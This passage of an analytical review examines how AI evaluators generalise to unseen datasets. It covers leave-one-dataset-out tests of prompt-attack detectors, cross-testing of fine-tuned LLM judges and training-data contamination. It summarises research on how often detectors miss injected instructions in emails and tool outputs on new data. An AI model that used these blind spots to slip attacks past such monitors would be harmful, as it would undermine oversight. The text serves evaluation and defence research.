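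The procedure takes K trainings, one for each dataset. Choosing settings can make it much more expensive. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe a related method for choosing settings for image classifiers: hold out each training domain in turn, average the results, pick the settings with the best average, and retrain on all the training domains. Using this inside leave-one-dataset-out, with H candidate settings, takes

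K · [H · (K − 1) + 1]

trainings. With 17 datasets and 20 candidate settings, that is 5,457. This is feasible for a small classifier that trains in minutes, but not for a large fine-tuned judge. Researchers can save most of this cost by fixing the settings in advance. Choosing them by the scores on the held-out datasets is also cheap, but the test is then no longer zero-shot.

### Prompt-attack detectors on 18 datasets

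In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied leave-one-dataset-out evaluation to detectors of malicious prompts. The 18 datasets contain about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. They include harmful requests, attempts to get around safety rules, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and ordinary benign text. Two of the datasets use the same system prompt and the same secret password for attackers to extract, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 datasets for the test.

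The detectors were logistic regressions, which convert a weighted sum of their inputs into a probability. Their inputs were a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt. For four language models, Fomin compared five-fold cross-validation over the pooled datasets with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
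|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last gap is 16.9 points if calculated from the rounded AUCs. A conventional test set did not help, since the AUC for Llama was 0.997 on test splits from the training datasets.

Two features of the method affect these gaps. Fomin chose which layer of each model to read partly by its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, which makes the held-out scores somewhat too favorable. Fomin also pooled the held-out predictions of all 17 detectors into one ranking, because eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class and so have no AUC of their own. However, pooling lowers the AUC if some detectors generally give higher scores than others, even when each ranks its own dataset well. Cross-validation has less of this problem because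 its five detectors train on nearly the same data.

Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids the pooling. Six of the datasets have official test splits, so Fomin could compare accuracy on a test split when training included other data from the same dataset with accuracy when the whole dataset was held out. The accuracy figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Test split, dataset used in training | Whole dataset held out | Gap (points) |
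|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and the deepset test split has only 116 items, so its gap could easily be due to chance. The four large gaps are far too big to be due to chance.

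### Whether dataset cues cause the gap

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing and about 14% for always naming the largest dataset. This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. Accuracy was 89.1% with the raw activations that the main detector used. Liu and He (2024) found a similar effect in images. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, they trained a network to identify which of three large image collections a picture came from, with 84.7% accuracy.

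A detector could therefore use dataset identity, but that does not prove that it does. If it did, removing the identifying information should help on new datasets. Fomin tried seven fixes:

- Training the detector so that a second network could not identify the dataset from its features improved the leave-one-dataset-out result by 0.4 points, with unstable effects on individual datasets.
- Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered it by 1.75 points. Removing random directions had almost no effect.
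- Three ways of reweighting the training examples, by dataset size or attack category, lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0 points.
- Balancing the classes made no difference.
- Deleting 22 suspicious features from the Gemma detector raised it by 0.7 points.

The failure of the second fix suggests that the directions identifying a dataset also carry information about attacks. Shortcuts may also be only part of the problem. Fomin found 14 features in Llama whose usefulness depended on particular training datasets, but deleting them changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, and he does not claim that they cause the gap. A new dataset may contain attacks that can't be learned from the other datasets.

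Cross-validation overestimates how well a detector will do on a new source, whether the detector relies on superficial cues or was trained on too few kinds of attack. Uncertainty about the cause therefore matters less for choosing a test than for improving the detector, since the first problem calls for removing the cues and the second for collecting more varied attacks.

A sceptic could still attribute the gap to the benchmark's unusual composition. Six datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so recognizing the dataset is enough to determine the label, as in the toy example. Datasets that contain both classes might show no gap.

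Fomin's control partly answers this. On five mixed-class datasets, the average gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out results was 12.5 points, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. These figures exclude BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. The paper also gives an average of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but that is hard to reconcile with its other results. The main detector was 63.1% accurate on BIPIA when that dataset was held out, so the gap there can't exceed 37 points, and the average weighted by dataset size can't exceed about 21.

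The 12.5-point result shows that the gap also occurs on test sets with more than one class. It does not fully isolate the effect of single-class training data, because it is unclear from the paper whether Fomin retrained the detectors without the single-class datasets. Even without those datasets, a mixed dataset can contain the same problem on a smaller scale, as RAGTruth does with its three tasks.

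### From one unseen dataset to another

Fomin's held-out accuracies for Llama range from 42.8% to 99.6%. HarmBench and AdvBench both consist entirely of harmful requests of the same general type, but accuracy was 42.8% on HarmBench and 90.8% on AdvBench. A developer who had tested on only one of them would have badly misjudged accuracy on the other. Accuracy also depends on the language model. On InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in tool outputs, the detector caught 98.9% of attacks when it read Llama's activations and none when it read those of Qwen-3.5-2B.

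Hallucination detectors vary just as much across datasets. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) reports leave-one-dataset-out AUCs from 59.2% to 91.3% for a detector of faulty reasoning steps. The paper describes this performance as strong across all held-out datasets, but 59.2% is not much better than guessing. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) trained detectors of medical hallucinations on one dataset at a time and tested each on four. With the model BioMistral-7B, a detector trained on artificially generated questions about medical research scored 0.954 on that dataset, 0.737 on expert-labelled questions from the same PubMedQA family, and 0.499 and 0.474 on two sets of medical exam questions. Testing on the expert-labelled questions alone would have suggested moderate transfer, while testing on either exam set alone would have suggested none.

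In image recognition, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on new data, across many architectures and kinds of change in the data. If this held for evaluators, developers could at least rank them by ordinary test scores. It did not hold in Fomin's experiment, where Llama had the lowest AUC in cross-validation but the second-highest in leave-one-dataset-out. However, four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the cross-validation scores are so close to 1 that they barely distinguish the models.

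*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests the premise more directly. It tracks language models through a fine-tuning run and measures whether gains on one unseen test set correlate with gains on another, after controlling for performance on familiar data. The correlation was positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others, and its sign for the same pair could differ between models. One held-out dataset is therefore a poor basis for general claims, even when the test is clean.

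Comparisons between evaluators may carry over to new datasets better than the scores themselves. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) used leave-one-dataset-out on four datasets to test an addition to SAPLMA, an existing hallucination detector. SAPLMA's macro-F1 ranged from 56.2 to 73.9 across the datasets, but the addition improved it on all four, by 2.6 to 4.3 points. The paper also found improvements in most, but not all, of its comparisons with other detectors. A developer choosing between two detectors could use results like these without knowing what either would score on a new dataset.

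### An average over which datasets?

Averaging over several held-out datasets reduces the dependence on any one of them, but it raises a statistical objection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that their version of the method assumes the training and test domains are drawn from a common distribution over domains. Public datasets are not random draws, because researchers build them where text is easy to obtain, copy each other's designs, and release what they happen to have. It is therefore unclear what larger population an average over 17 of them describes.

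Even if the datasets were a random sample, the average would be imprecise. Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for Llama's pooled AUC. The interval is narrow because of the number of prompts, and it covers uncertainty about these 17 datasets only. For generalizing to new datasets, the sample size is 17. The held-out accuracies average 80.6% with a standard deviation of about 16 points, which gives an interval of roughly 72% to 89% for the average over all such datasets. Accuracy on any single new dataset could fall well outside that range.

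The best available check on whether such averages are useful again comes from heart recordings. Leinonen and colleagues set aside one of their five sources, used the other four to predict performance on it, and repeated this for each source. Ordinary cross-validation overestimated the AUC by 4 to 11 points on average, depending on the kind of model. Holding out one source at a time removed most of this bias, with average errors between −3.0 and +0.4 points, but predictions for individual hospitals were much less reliable, with standard deviations of 3 to 14 points. Five sources is a small sample, and hospitals recording the same kind of signal may resemble each other more than text datasets do.

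The small negative errors may arise because each test uses a model trained on one source fewer than the final model, so the final model may do slightly better. This matters most when there are few datasets.

Held-out accuracy can be inflated when related datasets remain in training. When Fomin held out HarmBench and AdvBench one at a time, so that the detector could still train on the other, accuracy on the two together was 71.1%. When both were held out at once, it fell to 44.6%. Fomin also found exact duplicates between datasets, all of them benign prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out does not eliminate this leak, contrary to the paper's conclusion, because a copy of a held-out prompt can remain in another dataset used for training. These duplicates may partly explain some of the very high accuracies on benign datasets.

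These problems limit what the average can mean, but cross-validation is even less informative about new datasets, because it takes its test items from the same datasets as its training items. It is more defensible to report every leave-one-dataset-out score and give most weight to the datasets that resemble the intended use. An operator who screens emails would look at LLMail, where Fomin's detector caught 71.4% of the injected instructions, and at Enron, where it wrongly flagged 17.4% of ordinary emails. The overall average of 80.6% would hide both problems. Attackers can also change their text in response to the detector, so no fixed collection of datasets represents what they will try next.

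## How trained judges do outside their own test sets

Leave-one-dataset-out testing takes a lot of compute for large judges, so researchers have mostly run already-trained judges on test sets built by other groups instead.

### How developers train a judge

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps for training a judge. Developers first collect questions, answers from several language models, and verdicts on those answers from people or a stronger model. They then write a prompt template that sets the output format as either a choice between two answers (pairwise selection) or a score for one answer, often from 1 to 5 (pointwise grading). Finally, they fine-tune an open model to produce the collected verdicts.

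In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) took 105,000 questions from public instruction datasets, paired answers from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score both answers in each pair. They used 100,000 questions for training and 5,000 for testing. No question appears in both sets, but the sets share question categories, answering models, grader and template. A high test score therefore shows that the judge can reproduce GPT-4's verdicts on similar pairs in the same template.

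Most developers split one pool of data into training and test sets because it is easy and cheap. GPT-4's verdicts for the JudgeLM training data cost about $4,000, and a second dataset with other answers and independent labels would have added to that cost. PandaLM, another judge from 2023, is a partial exception because its developers trained it on GPT-3.5's verdicts but had people label the test set.

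### Four judges on each other's test sets

In a study first posted in March 2024, Huang and colleagues ran each of four released judges on the others' test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus grades one answer at a time, and Auto-J was trained to do both. The table also includes MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. The last column shows the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores, and the others show accuracy in percent. Dashes mark results that were not reported.

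| Judge | JudgeLM set | PandaLM set | Auto-J set | MT-Bench | Prometheus set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 48.7 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 55.2 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 51.7 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 53.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus-13B, grading each answer separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 66.9 | 0.742 |

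On its own test set, JudgeLM is within two points of GPT-4's accuracy, but on MT-Bench it is 18 points behind. MT-Bench is harder for both models, with GPT-4's accuracy falling by 17 points and JudgeLM's by 34. About half of JudgeLM's drop therefore seems to come from being tested on unfamiliar data.

GPT-4 supplied the labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus sets, so its own scores on them are not an upper limit on quality. Zhu and colleagues labelled the JudgeLM set with a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and Huang and colleagues tested a November 2023 version. The 84.2% therefore mostly measures how often the two versions agree. Prometheus may score higher than GPT-4 (0.864 to 0.742) only because it imitates the labelling model more closely.

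Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges are overfitted to their own evaluation schemes. The table supports this when the format changes, but much less when only the dataset changes. On PandaLM's own test set, Auto-J beats PandaLM and JudgeLM nearly matches it. Zhu and colleagues put JudgeLM-7B ahead of PandaLM on this dataset, by 65.1% to 59.3%, in a test they call "zero-shot". By their count, 49% of the dataset's questions belong to categories that JudgeLM's data lacks.

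### Wrong format or wrong judgement

Prometheus was right on only 24.6% of JudgeLM's test pairs. Guessing at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would give 33%, so poor judgement alone is an unlikely explanation. When Huang and colleagues had Prometheus grade each answer separately and then compared the scores, accuracy rose to 54.2%, so the pairwise format had lowered it by about 30 points. Separate grading may account for some of the remaining gap, since two grades on a coarse scale will sometimes tie. On Auto-J's test set, Prometheus with separate grading did better than both JudgeLM and PandaLM, although only those two had pairwise training.

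JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J had a different problem on LLMBar, a dataset of answer pairs for testing judges. They often chose the more polished answer even when it was wrong. In LLMBar's four adversarial parts, the wrong answer looks better on the surface, for example because it is longer or more fluent. The three judges scored between 59% and 70% on the ordinary pairs but only 17% to 47% on the adversarial ones, where random guessing would get 50%. GPT-4 scored 93.5% on the ordinary pairs and 64% to 77% on the adversarial ones. Both kinds of pair use the same format, so the format can't explain the drop.

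Many low scores mix the two problems. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built 350 pairs from GPT-4o's correct and incorrect answers to hard questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. They showed each pair to the judge twice, in both orders, and marked contradictory verdicts as wrong. The older fine-tuned judges scored between 13% and 40%, and Tan and colleagues looked into why:

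- PandaLM declared a tie in 479 of 700 verdicts and gave no usable answer in another 62.
- One version of Prometheus 2 gave no usable answer in 246 of 700.
- PandaLM and JudgeLM can read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments), so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long answers.
- JudgeLM-7B gave inconsistent verdicts on 60% of pairs when the order changed.

Tan and colleagues compare these scores with a random baseline of 50%, but random guessing gets only 25% when a judge must be right in both answer orders. JudgeLM-7B scored 25.1%, about the same as guessing, and the Prometheus 2 models scored somewhat higher, at 35% to 40%.

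Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of format more directly by adding or removing a reference answer in the prompt. They trained small-scale versions of JudgeLM on 3,500 items each.

| Training prompts | Agreement with GPT-4, no reference | Agreement with GPT-4, with reference |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| With reference | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| Mixture of both | 76.9% | 80.4% |

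A judge trained without reference answers did worse when given one, even though a reference should make judging easier. Removing the reference from a judge trained with one did almost no harm, although Zhu and colleagues describe the problem as occurring in both directions. Training on a mix of prompts with and without references solved the problem, at least for this small change in format. Developers can therefore often fix a format failure by varying the training prompts, or avoid it by using the judge only in the format it was trained on, but neither remedy would stop a judge from preferring a polished wrong answer.

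### Are these judges just classifiers?

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier", which matches inputs to labels and no longer follows general instructions. To test this, they trained three new models on each judge's training data. The first was Vicuna-7B, a language model that wrote out its verdicts. The second was the same model with an output layer that could only choose a label or score. The third was DeBERTa, a classifier about a twentieth of the size. On JudgeLM's test set, the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% respectively. On the Prometheus set, the scores they gave correlated with each other at 0.95 or higher, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63.

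This shows that a small classifier is enough to do well on these test sets, but the larger judges may not work like classifiers on other data. Models trained on the same labels tend to agree on similar items, however they reach their verdicts. A better test would check whether the classifier and the larger judges also make the same mistakes on unfamiliar datasets.

The evidence on instructions is more direct but mixed. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept their old output order when asked to explain before giving a verdict. Rewriting the prompt to ask specifically about factuality or toxicity slightly lowered the accuracy of Auto-J and Prometheus in all eight comparisons. But on SALAD-Bench, a safety dataset, a similar change raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. Huang and colleagues do not account for this result when they conclude that the prompts had no effect.

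Huang and colleagues' baseline is also a problem. They compare the fine-tuned judge with GPT-4, but showing that fine-tuning destroyed a general ability requires comparing the judge with the same model before fine-tuning. The original models were often very poor judges. Zhu and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of their questions. On JudgeBench, Mistral-7B scored about 7% with either of two prompts, and with one of them it chose the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts. Prometheus2-7b, which is based on Mistral-7B, scored 34.9%.

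So the label describes the rigid output of JudgeLM and PandaLM fairly well. It is less convincing as a claim that fine-tuning removed judging ability, because these small models had little to lose. The study gives good support for its more modest conclusion that the four judges could not replace GPT-4 in general.

### Broader training in CompassJudger-2

Later developers tried to avoid narrow training by mixing more kinds of data. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), for example, trains evaluators on five evaluation tasks at once. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, combined several sources in July 2025:

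- public judging data, with outdated verdicts rewritten and prompt templates varied
- preference data, for which a larger model wrote explanations
- new judgments of factual answers and of writing style
- ordinary instruction-following data

They compared the resulting judges with the general models they started from, Qwen2.5-Instruct.

| Model | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench | Average |
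|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1 | 23.2 | 69.0 | 79.7 | 57.3 |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | 60.5 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 91.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.0 | 59.8 | 75.0 | 85.6 | 70.9 |
| CompassJudger-2-32B | 62.2 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 73.3 |

The 7B judge gained 15 points on average, and two thirds of that came from JudgeBench, where the original model had done very badly. The 32B judge gained only 2.5 points and did slightly worse than its original on two of the four benchmarks. RISE-Judge-7B, a narrower judge, scored 88.2 on RewardBench but 40.5 on JudgeBench, so a good result on one benchmark did not guarantee a good result on another.

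Zhang and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt saying that users prefer more detailed answers. RISE-Judge-32B lost 10.7 points on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, while CompassJudger-2 was less affected. This suggests that varied training helps judges handle changes in prompt format. Removing the ordinary instruction data had little effect on judging, so the benefit probably comes from variety in the judging data.

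CompassJudger-2's training data may overlap with JudgeBench, which takes its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU. The training data include judgments of answers to MMLU, but Zhang and colleagues cite the MMLU-Pro paper for that dataset.

### When fine-tuning makes a large judge worse

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, May 2026) compared small and large judges before and after the same training. The judges were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Latxa, a Llama 3.1 model adapted to Basque. The training data were the 100,000 graded answers used to train Prometheus, in English and in machine translations into Spanish and Basque.

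The in-domain test, RECON, has 500 items made in much the same way as the training data: a GPT model wrote answers intended to merit each score from 1 to 5. The out-of-domain test, FLASK, has 2,000 items that people scored. The table gives the correlation with the reference scores. For FLASK, it also gives the mean squared error, where lower is better. Arrows separate the values before and after fine-tuning.

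| Judge | Language | RECON, correlation | FLASK, correlation | FLASK, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | English | 0.526 → 0.841 | 0.301 → 0.393 | 3.16 → 3.84 |
| 8B | Spanish | 0.501 → 0.723 | 0.193 → 0.258 | 2.94 → 4.18 |
| 8B | Basque | 0.460 → 0.735 | 0.213 → 0.308 | 3.35 → 3.04 |
| 70B | English | 0.803 → 0.900 | 0.594 → 0.440 | 1.48 → 3.02 |
| 70B | Spanish | 0.705 → 0.856 | 0.476 → 0.350 | 1.66 → 2.68 |
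| 70B | Basque | 0.750 → 0.831 | 0.424 → 0.336 | 2.50 → 2.08 |

Fine-tuning improved every judge on RECON. On FLASK, it raised correlations for the small judge but lowered them for the 70B judge, in all three languages. A developer who tested only on RECON would have chosen the fine-tuned 70B judge over the original, which did better on FLASK.

Training made the small judge better at ordering answers on FLASK, but in English and Spanish its scores moved further from the human scores. Its correlation in English was still well below that of the large model without task training. GPT-5.2, also not trained for the task, reached 0.684.

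Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the skill and learned some of it, whereas the large one already had it and mainly learned to give too many high scores. With each pass through the training data, the 70B judge gave more answers the top score of 5. Its correlations fell most on criteria such as logical correctness and factuality, and rose slightly on conciseness and readability. Elsewhere, the paper reports a correlation of 0.524 instead of 0.594 for what appears to be the same 70B model before fine-tuning on English FLASK, but the fine-tuned judge's correlation is lower than both.

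One model family and one training set are too little evidence to conclude that fine-tuning harms large judges in general. On JudgeBench, the Skywork judges outscored the Llama 3.1 models they were fine-tuned from, by 12.6 points at 8B and 5.1 points at 70B. The larger model gained less both here and in the CompassJudger-2 results, so developers of large judges have more reason to check whether fine-tuning helps at all on unfamiliar data.

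The study also included versions 1 and 2 of Prometheus. They scored almost the same on English RECON (0.828 and 0.826), but version 2 scored higher on English FLASK (0.477, compared with 0.275 for version 1). Version 2 had pairwise as well as pointwise training, which may have helped, but it also started from a newer base model.

### Newer judges on held-out benchmarks

In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on written discussions among several models about answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They state that none of the questions or answers appear in their four test benchmarks. The judge scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, compared with 65.8% for the 70B Skywork judge. The main comparison leaves out Qwen3-14B, the model they started from, so it doesn't show how much of this lead is due to the training.

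Requiring the right verdict in both orders lowers the two scores to 68.0% and 54.7%. For the same Skywork judge on JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues report 57.4% and Zhang and colleagues report 50.7%. Comparing scores between papers is therefore risky even when the judge and the benchmark have the same names.

In Qian and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general reasoning model, had a better average rank than all eight of the earlier specialised judges. But like fine-tuned judges, general models can do much worse on some datasets than on others. *SLMJury* (2026) tested models that had not been trained as judges, and Qwen2.5-7B was 95.9% accurate on mathematics but 58.7% on general reasoning.

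Some newer judges still have trouble when the format changes. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained judges of images and text to grade single items, then tested them on pairs from a held-out dataset, MJ-Bench. The performance of the judge trained to imitate example verdicts dropped sharply. A judge trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts, did better, with macro-F1 scores of 82.2 on safety and 60.6 on whether an image matches its description.

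Qian and colleagues also trained their judge further on 200 to 500 examples for each benchmark, taken from related but separate datasets. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on JudgeBench and by 1.1 to 2.5 points on the other three benchmarks. Full in-domain training would probably add more, since these gains came from so few examples.

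## Overlap between training and test data

Developers can keep a dataset out of training and still train on some of its contents, because dataset makers copy from each other and use the same public sources. An evaluator may then do well on those items because it has memorized them. How much this helps depends on what the training and test data share.

### Kinds of overlap

| Shared material | What the evaluator could remember | Example |
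|---|---|---|
| Whole items with their labels | The verdict | A labelled prompt that appears in two collections |
| Prompts, but with new responses | The answer to the question | A judge that grades fresh solutions to math problems from its training data |
| Source documents, but with new claims | Facts and phrases from the document | Two fact-checking datasets that use the same Wikipedia page |
| Items that one dataset adapted from another | Verdicts, answers or phrases, depending on the changes | VitaminC's revisions of FEVER examples |

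Sometimes the overlap is obvious, as with SummaC, a consistency checker whose training data include VitaminC. Overlap is easier to miss when a test set adapts items from another dataset, because the two have different names. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a test of reward models, adapts all but 200 of its 2,985 pairs from earlier datasets. These include AlpacaEval and MT-Bench for chat, LLMBar for deceptively polished answers, XSTest for safety, HumanEvalPack for code and PRM800K for mathematics. A developer who has never used RewardBench may still have trained on one of these datasets, or on the older data they draw on.

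In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) compared the effect of exact copies of test questions in training data with that of looser resemblance. They fine-tuned three language models on general instructions mixed with a small set of benchmark questions, each repeated three times. They also trained a clean version of each model on the same number of examples, without benchmark questions. The benchmarks were MMLU, which has exam questions on many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The table gives average accuracy over the three models.

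| Test questions | MMLU, clean | MMLU, leaked | TruthfulQA, clean | TruthfulQA, leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leaked questions | 56.6% | 90.6% | 43.9% | 97.9% |
| Paraphrases of the leaked questions | 55.7% | 88.3% | 41.6% | 96.8% |
| Other questions from the same benchmark | 54.3% | 62.9% | 43.1% | 89.1% |

Rewording the leaked questions removed almost none of the advantage. Training on some questions also raised scores on others from the same benchmark, by 9 points on MMLU and 46 on TruthfulQA. Chai and colleagues count this as contamination too, although datasets with training and test splits are normally used this way. The right answers in TruthfulQA may share a pattern, such as denying a popular belief, that a model can learn from a few examples.

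These models answered questions rather than judging answers, and test data was deliberately and repeatedly included in their training. Their gains therefore don't reliably show how much accidental overlap would help an evaluator. The result for paraphrases still matters because the usual methods of searching for overlap look for exact wording and can miss paraphrases.

### How researchers search for overlap

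The simplest way to check for overlap is substring search. The researcher standardizes spacing and capitalization, then searches the training data for part of each test item, such as its first 80 characters. An n-gram search looks for any run of n consecutive words that a test item shares with the training data, wherever it occurs in the text.

The prompt "Write a short poem about the sea in winter" contains three 7-grams. A training prompt that ends in "summer" instead of "winter" shares two of them, so a 7-gram search flags it. The same search misses "Compose some verse on the wintry ocean", which asks for the same thing. It also misses an exact copy of "Name a color of the rainbow", because that prompt has only six words. A smaller n would find more copies, but it would also flag more prompts that share only a common phrase.

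Near-duplicate clustering measures how similar two items are. If A and B are their sets of n-grams, a common measure is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two poem prompts share two of their four distinct 7-grams, so their similarity is 0.5. The researcher links all pairs above a chosen similarity, treats each connected group as a cluster, and puts each whole cluster in either the training or the test data so that near-copies don't end up in both. Comparing embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, can catch paraphrases that share no n-grams, but it may also link items that only share a topic.

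A verbatim search gives only a lower bound on overlap because it misses rewritten items. *soft contamination* (2026) makes this criticism of the n-gram filters that language model developers typically use. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that test items also reach training data through blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups. These may keep a problem's structure but change its wording.

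The number of confirmed matches is a lower bound on overlap, but the raw count can be too high because it can include false matches. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, searched their training data for 13-grams from benchmark prompts and found that about 23% of the flagged examples were false alarms. They then searched both prompts and responses for matches as short as five words, and used a language model to discard common phrases. This second search found no further real overlap, though it too depended on shared wording.

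### Skywork-Reward and RewardBench

An earlier paper from the same team, *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, October 2024), described two reward models trained on about 82,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The larger one topped the RewardBench leaderboard. While preparing the paper, the researchers heard from the RewardBench team that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

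The overlapping prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. In the Magpie method, a language model receives an empty chat template and writes the user's request itself, so nobody had knowingly copied the prompts. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert, the lead author of RewardBench, wrote that he would never have expected a Magpie dataset to be contaminated. The RewardBench team suspects that Meta had trained Llama on the prompts and that the model reproduced them. Llama could have been trained on them without anyone using RewardBench, since some of the benchmark's LLMBar prompts come from Alpaca, a popular set of training instructions.

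Liu and colleagues counted the matches with the RewardBench team's script, which looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words. They then removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and called the result version 0.2. The table also shows two other datasets that developers often use to train reward models.

| Training dataset | Training prompts flagged | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.1 (original) | 5,402 | 673 |
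| Skywork v0.2 (cleaned) | 445 | 460 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the flagged training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%. The remaining matches were spread across the other sources in the training data. Overlap was also common elsewhere, so models trained on Preference 700K would not have been clean baselines.

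Liu and colleagues retrained both models on the cleaned data and tested them on RewardBench again.

| Model | Training data | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| | Cleaned | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Original | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| | Cleaned | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

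Both averages rose slightly. The paper says that scores rose in every category except Chat, but the 27B model's Chat score rose and its Chat Hard score fell. Liu and colleagues point out that real contamination should have made the original scores higher. They suggest that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences. Removing every remaining match gave almost the same results.

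The experiment shows that the models could score highly without the removed pairs. A plausible reason is that only the prompts overlapped. The preferred and rejected responses in Magpie Ultra came from Llama, while those in RewardBench came from other sources, so the models could not learn from the training data which RewardBench response was right. Singh and colleagues' judges did gain about five points on questions they had trained on, but those were math problems with a single answer to remember, unlike many chat requests.

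The retraining is much weaker evidence that the overlap had no effect. Liu and colleagues used a small validation set to decide when to stop training, which may itself have raised the scores. They did not report a control that removed 5,000 pairs at random. The differences are also small. The 27B model's drop on Chat Hard, the category with the LLMBar prompts, amounts to about seven of 456 pairs. The 8B model started from Llama 3.1, the family suspected of having trained on these prompts, so the prompts may not have been new to it even after the preference data was cleaned.

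A better test is to compare the two versions on other benchmarks too. If overlap had raised the original RewardBench scores, the cleaned models should have lost more there than elsewhere. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives scores for both versions on six other benchmarks. After cleaning, the 8B model's average across the six fell from 66.4 to 65.1, while the 27B model's rose from 66.6 to 67.4. These results show no sign that RewardBench in particular had been inflated, but the scores vary too much between versions to rule out a small effect. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style, the 8B model dropped by 7.1 points and the 27B model by only 0.9, so a rise of half a point on another benchmark means very little.

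*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI's successor to RewardBench, uses mostly new prompts. About 70% come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and the researchers checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Overlap can't explain the whole drop, because the new test is harder in other ways. In most categories, a model must pick the best of four responses instead of two, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

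### PIGuard and the form of the training data

A search for shared text can also miss the similarity that matters most. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu (2026) tested fifteen released prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA contains emails, tables and code answers, some with injected instructions. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a calendar or a customer database. In both, the detector screens the text the tools return.

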